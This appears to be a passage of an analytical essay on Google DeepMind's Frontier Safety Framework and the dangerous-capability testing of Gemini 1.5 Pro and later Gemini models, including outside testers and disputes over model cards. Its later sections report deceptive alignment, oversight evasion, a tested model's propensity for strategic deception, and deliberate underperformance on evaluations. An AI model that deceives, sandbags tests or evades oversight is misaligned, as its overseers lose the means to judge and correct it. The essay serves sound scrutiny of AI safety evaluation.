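| FSF domain | Critical Capability Levels in 2024 | Closest test of 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware | Self-proliferation challenges |
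| Biosecurity | Significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat; significantly help an expert develop a new one | CBRN knowledge |
| Cybersecurity | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organisations; enable an amateur to carry out severe attacks | Hacking exercises and vulnerability detection |
| Machine learning R&D | Significantly speed up AI research, for example by tripling the pace of progress in algorithms; fully automate it at a fraction of the labour cost | None listed |
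| No domain | None | Persuasion studies |

The tests match the framework most closely on autonomy, where the challenges consist of steps that a self-copying model would have to take. No test is listed for machine learning research, although the framework set a critical capability level (CCL) for it. The framework had no CCL for persuasion, despite four studies of it, and Mowshowitz presumed that this was an oversight Google would correct. Chemical, radiological and nuclear risks also had no CCLs, but Google DeepMind said it was already testing for these risks and might add them to the framework.

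Three of the seven CCLs, the two in biosecurity and the one about amateur hackers, concern how much a model helps a person. To measure that directly, testers would compare people who use the model with people who don't. The persuasion studies were the only ones on Google's list with human participants, and they tested the one area for which the FSF had no threshold.

### Aims and commitments

Within days of Google DeepMind publishing the framework, Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) pointed out in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* that it often uses the word "aim" but never "commit". Google DeepMind described levels of protection but did not tie them to test results, so nobody could tell which protections a model at a given CCL would get. It also did not promise to publish results or announce when a model had passed an early warning test. Stein-Perlman thought the testing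 plans seemed reasonable, but argued that a company shouldn't get much credit for plans it has not committed to.

A senior DeepMind employee replied in the comments that the company preferred to try out the framework first because the science was at an early stage. The employee added that DeepMind was running the tests anyway and cited Gemini 1.5's dangerous-capability results as proof. In August 2024, DeepMind's safety team accepted that the framework contained no commitments but said the important thing was whether the work got done. The team considered the Gemini 1.5 tests enough "to rule out extreme risk with high confidence".

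The results support that claim best for the CCLs that describe a model acting alone. The model couldn't install a Bitcoin wallet, so it is a long way from sustaining copies of itself on rented servers. It also solved none of the 13 Hack the Box exercises, so it probably couldn't carry out whole cyberattacks, though its high score on easier exercises makes this less certain.

The support is weaker for the CCLs about helping people. A model that fails a whole task can still be useful to someone who supplies the missing steps, and 1.5 Pro passed more than half of the self-proliferation milestones. Knowledge questions are a similarly limited test in biosecurity. A model can score badly on them and still help a patient user find and apply published information, or score well and give poor practical advice.

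No listed test covered machine learning research, so the team had to rely on the model's general weakness. It is hard to believe that a model with these scores could triple the pace of progress at a leading laboratory, but that is a judgement about the model as a whole.

The testers also may not have seen the model's full abilities. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines a model's capabilities to include whatever people could get from it with "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and scaffolding. But it lists better methods of drawing out those abilities, meant to keep testers from underestimating a model, as future work. Google DeepMind also had not published the scores that would trigger its early warnings, so an outsider could not tell how close 25 of 45 milestones came to triggering one.

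The team was probably right that 1.5 Pro posed no extreme risk. Mowshowitz reached much the same view from experience with other models of similar strength. But the published tests alone don't justify the team's high confidence in every domain, so that confidence must have come partly from the same kind of general judgement.

### Later versions

The first FSF dealt only with people misusing models. The DeepMind employee who answered Stein-Perlman explained that the company expected deliberate misuse to become a danger before models that act against human wishes did. According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, that version, dated 4 February 2025, added deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals.

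Google also filled the gap that Mowshowitz had noticed. Version 3.0 followed on 22 September 2025, and Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that year treats harmful manipulation as a separate domain. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says a model reaches the harmful manipulation CCL if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm is likely to result. Google DeepMind still calls this threshold exploratory. Charm Offensive did not measure this ability, since a model can be pleasant to talk to without changing anyone's beliefs. Web of Lies came closer, but its questions about tomatoes were not high-stakes.

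Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, also covers all four CBRN domains and adds Tracked Capability Levels for abilities that could cause significant but less than severe harm. One of these levels concerns a model that understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight. The closest early equivalent is the set of self-reasoning tests from March 2024, which Google left off its list for 1.5 Pro.

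Google DeepMind no longer tests its models at fixed intervals. It now assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, apart from some low-risk releases, and assesses later versions again if it judges that their abilities have grown enough to matter. This gives the company more discretion than a three-month rule.

Version 3.1 partly answers Stein-Perlman's complaint about protections. It recommends a security level for each CCL and requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before the general release of any model that reaches a CCL. Google DeepMind can still accept weaker security if, for example, other companies protect similar models no better. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, describes the new version as an improvement that still relies on the company's internal judgement, with little external accountability.

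## Outside testers, outside readers and later Google reports

Google also paid outside groups to test Gemini 1.5 Pro. They came from universities, civil society and business, and Google chose them for their knowledge of cybersecurity, CBRN weapons or harms to society.

### What the outside testers could do

The groups had access to the model for "a number of weeks", according to a passage from the May revision reproduced in the comments on Stein-Perlman's *AI companies aren’t really using external evaluators* (2024). They could chat with it or send it prompts from their own programs, but they could not inspect its internal workings. Some groups worked full time, others one to three days a week. Some attacked the model by hand and described what happened, and others built automatic tests and reported numerical results. Each group designed its own tests but met regularly with Google staff,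 who suggested what to look at next.

Google gave them the February 2024 version of 1.5 Pro, so their results don't cover the updated model in the May revision.

The testers could turn the safety filters down or off. These filters are separate software that blocks certain prompts or answers, so a model without them can still refuse requests because of its safety training. Stein-Perlman objected that Google shared only models with this training and did not let outsiders fine-tune them.

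How much this matters depends on the attacker. Testers checking what ordinary users could do need somewhat more access than users will have, because if they still can't get dangerous help, users probably can't either. Checking what a thief could do with stolen weights takes far deeper access, since a thief could train the refusals away. Turning off the filters helps testers assess the risk from ordinary users but hardly helps at all with the risk from theft, and it may not even have given them an advantage over the public. For a later model, *Gemini 2.5* describes the testers' control over filters as the same as in AI Studio, Google's public tool for developers.

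One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post had heard an employee of an AI company call external evaluators "very slow" and much worse than the company at drawing out a model's abilities. That may be true, but outside testing also means the public doesn't have to take the company's word, as long as evaluators can publish their results.

### What they found

According to Mowshowitz's brief summary of the findings, testers complained about representational harms much like those Google had discussed itself, the CBRN tests found nothing important, and the model had improved only marginally at cybersecurity. The summary doesn't make clear whether the testers or Google judged that gain marginal, but Google DeepMind assigned the severity ratings.

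Google published a summary, not the testers' own reports, so readers can't see which prompts the groups tried, how long they persisted, or whether they agreed with Google's ratings. If Google had rated a weakness as minor when a group had called it serious, the summary might not show the disagreement.

Google did not name the groups. Stein-Perlman wrote that they "apparently" included the UK AI Safety Institute. Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini, but they did not specify which. The institute probably tested 1.5 Pro, but neither article cites any results.

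### Blind votes on Chatbot Arena

Better independent evidence exists on how good the models were. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, the chance that a model rated *R₁* beats one rated *R₂* is

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time, so a model ranked several places below another can still win nearly half of their contests.

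In the results that Mowshowitz quotes, 1.5 Pro came second, behind OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Flash came ninth. Pro was also well ahead of its April version, which supports Google's claim of rapid improvement with evidence from tests that Google did not choose. Flash's result was arguably more impressive, because every model above it was considerably larger and came from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic.

The votes measure which answers people prefer, not whether a model is safe. A visitor who asks for something harmful may well prefer a clear answer to a refusal, so a model could gain votes by refusing less. A high rank also wouldn't show whether a model can break into a server.

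### How readers judged the safety chapter

Few people wrote about the safety chapter when it came out. Synthedia left it out of its comparison. Stein-Perlman's post on external evaluators at first missed the passage on Google's outside testing of 1.5 Pro, which was on page 71 of a very long file. Stein-Perlman corrected the post after Mary Phuong, the lead author of the March 2024 paper on dangerous-capability tests, pointed out the mistake.

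Mowshowitz went through the chapter step by step and, despite asking three times where the results were, concluded that "the safety testing process seems robust". Mowshowitz began that verdict with "Given what we already know about other similar models". By May 2024 people had plenty of experience with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which Mowshowitz considered roughly as capable as 1.5 Pro, and nothing suggested that models of this strength were very dangerous, so Google's tests only had to confirm that 1.5 Pro was no exception.

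That reasoning would not work for a model well ahead of all the others, because readers would have no similar model to learn from and would need the missing results. Mowshowitz saw this too, and wrote that the question was how things would change as capabilities advanced.

Mowshowitz also disliked Google's use of "safety" to mean a drop in toxic language or in other answers that Google didn't want, and thought the company should stop overloading the word.

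In a model card updated on 9 May 2025, Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "safer than Gemini 1.5" when discussing how often the model broke the content rules. Google also disclosed in the card that 2.5 Pro had triggered an early warning for its ability to help with serious cyberattacks. Both statements can be true, but a reader who saw only the first would get the wrong idea of how the risk had changed.

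### The missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet, but published no model card or safety report with it. Nolan and Kahn reported that critics thought this broke several promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to cover limitations, bias, the results of adversarial testing, and dangerous capabilities as far as Google could responsibly disclose them. In Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to be open about its safety evaluations, except for sensitive information, and to explain what part outsiders played in them.

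A Google spokesperson told the reporters on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer their questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested it. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute compared the release to bringing a car or plane to market first and looking into its safety later.

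A six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on 16 April. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager", according to Kahn and Nolan (2025) in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. To explain the lack of results, he suggested that Google either had not finished testing before the release or was withholding results until the model left its "preview" stage. Gülen (2025) reported in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that other experts were disappointed that the card did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework.

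Google said that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a detailed report would follow with the final version. The White House promise, as Nolan and Kahn describe it, set no deadline, which gives Google's position some support. But the promise covered public releases, and a preview that the public can use is still a public release. A safety report is also most useful if it is available by the time people start using a model.

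Google's record with Gemini 1.5 is a fairer standard for its later reporting than its promises alone, and the comparison gives some support to both Google and its critics. Google released its February 2024 report with the limited preview of 1.5 Pro, but the report contained little about safety, and the dangerous-capability results followed about three months later. In 2025, Google published such results for 2.5 Pro within seven weeks of the model's release, which was faster, but the public could already use the model during that time.

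Nolan and Kahn did not make this comparison in either article, but Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, came close. All Global News' *Google AI Model Report* cites him as saying that Google had last published dangerous-capability results in June 2024, for a model announced that February. The model must be 1.5 Pro, although Google first published that model's results in May. If Woodside was right, Google had gone most of a year without publishing any such results, including for the Gemini 2.0 models.

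In the April card, Google promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". By 9 May it had dropped that sentence and put the results in the card, which had grown to 17 pages. The dispute continued in August, when British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments in a letter reported by Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

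### What the later reports disclose

Google used the Gemini 1.5 results as a baseline in a chart in the updated card, which shows 1.5 Pro's hacking scores from the May revision. Google notes in a footnote that the model's performance had "since increased significantly". It attributes the increase to better training after the initial stage and better scaffolding, but does not separate the two effects, so nobody can tell how much more the original model could have done with better tools. Still, the scores published in 2024 probably understated what 1.5 Pro could do.

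The full report on the 2.5 models followed in June 2025. That November, Google published a separate safety report, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), on its next major model.

| | Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version given to outside testers | February version | Preview from May | "Similar earlier version" |
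| Outside findings | Short summary on bias, CBRN and cyber | Summaries by domain, with deception and radicalisation added | Summaries by domain, with sabotage of AI research added |
| Who the testers were | Types of organisation | Types of organisation, plus an unnamed government body | "Third party evaluator(s)"; one laboratory named for a separate trial |
| Critical Capability Levels | Framework not yet in force | None reached; early warning for cyber | None reached; early warning for cyber |

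The later reports give much more detail on what the outside testers did. For 2.5 Pro, a team of specialists played attackers planning a chemical or biological attack with limited time and resources. Graders then judged whether the plan was scientifically and practically feasible. The model often gave accurate information, but its steps were too general to help an attacker. In cybersecurity, outside testers found a marked improvement over 1.5 Pro.

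The report on Gemini 3 Pro also presents a worrying finding separately from Google's response to it. Outside testers found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances. Google's experts accepted that this could affect users in rare cases, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at acting unnoticed and at understanding its own situation. Readers have enough detail to disagree with that judgement, but they had little basis for questioning Google's 2024 summary, which simply called a gain marginal.

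Google had also improved some of its own methods. To test manipulation, it recruited 610 people and had some of them read arguments on flashcards instead of talking to the model. This gave it the comparison group that the 2024 Hidden Agenda study had lacked. It also considered early results from a Panoplia Laboratories trial in which novices did real laboratory work with help from AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with the internet alone. Google's 2024 list had included no such direct test of practical help. Google described the trial's outcome but gave no figures.

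In all three cases, outsiders tested an earlier version of the model than the one Google released. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google argued that its own tests showed no material difference between the two. Google also still withheld some of its warning thresholds. In *Gemini 2.5*, it disclosed that the threshold on a set of machine learning research tasks was an average score above human performance, but it did not give the score.

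Google can also change its thresholds. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of 2.5 that reasons for longer, had triggered the early warning for CBRN. Gemini 3 Pro did not, but by then Google had revised the framework to focus more on expected real-world harm than on ability alone. The change may be an improvement, but it means that the lack of a warning doesn't show that the newer model knows less about weapons.

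In October 2026 Google published a broader report, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It has separate sections on independent testing, work with other third parties, and elicitation, meaning the methods testers use to draw out a model's full abilities. The CBRN chapter also covers "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", the possibility that a model recognises a test and does badly on purpose. Gemini 1.5 Pro was probably too weak for this to have affected its scores, but for a stronger model, a score of zero is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability until testers have ruled out deliberate underperformance.
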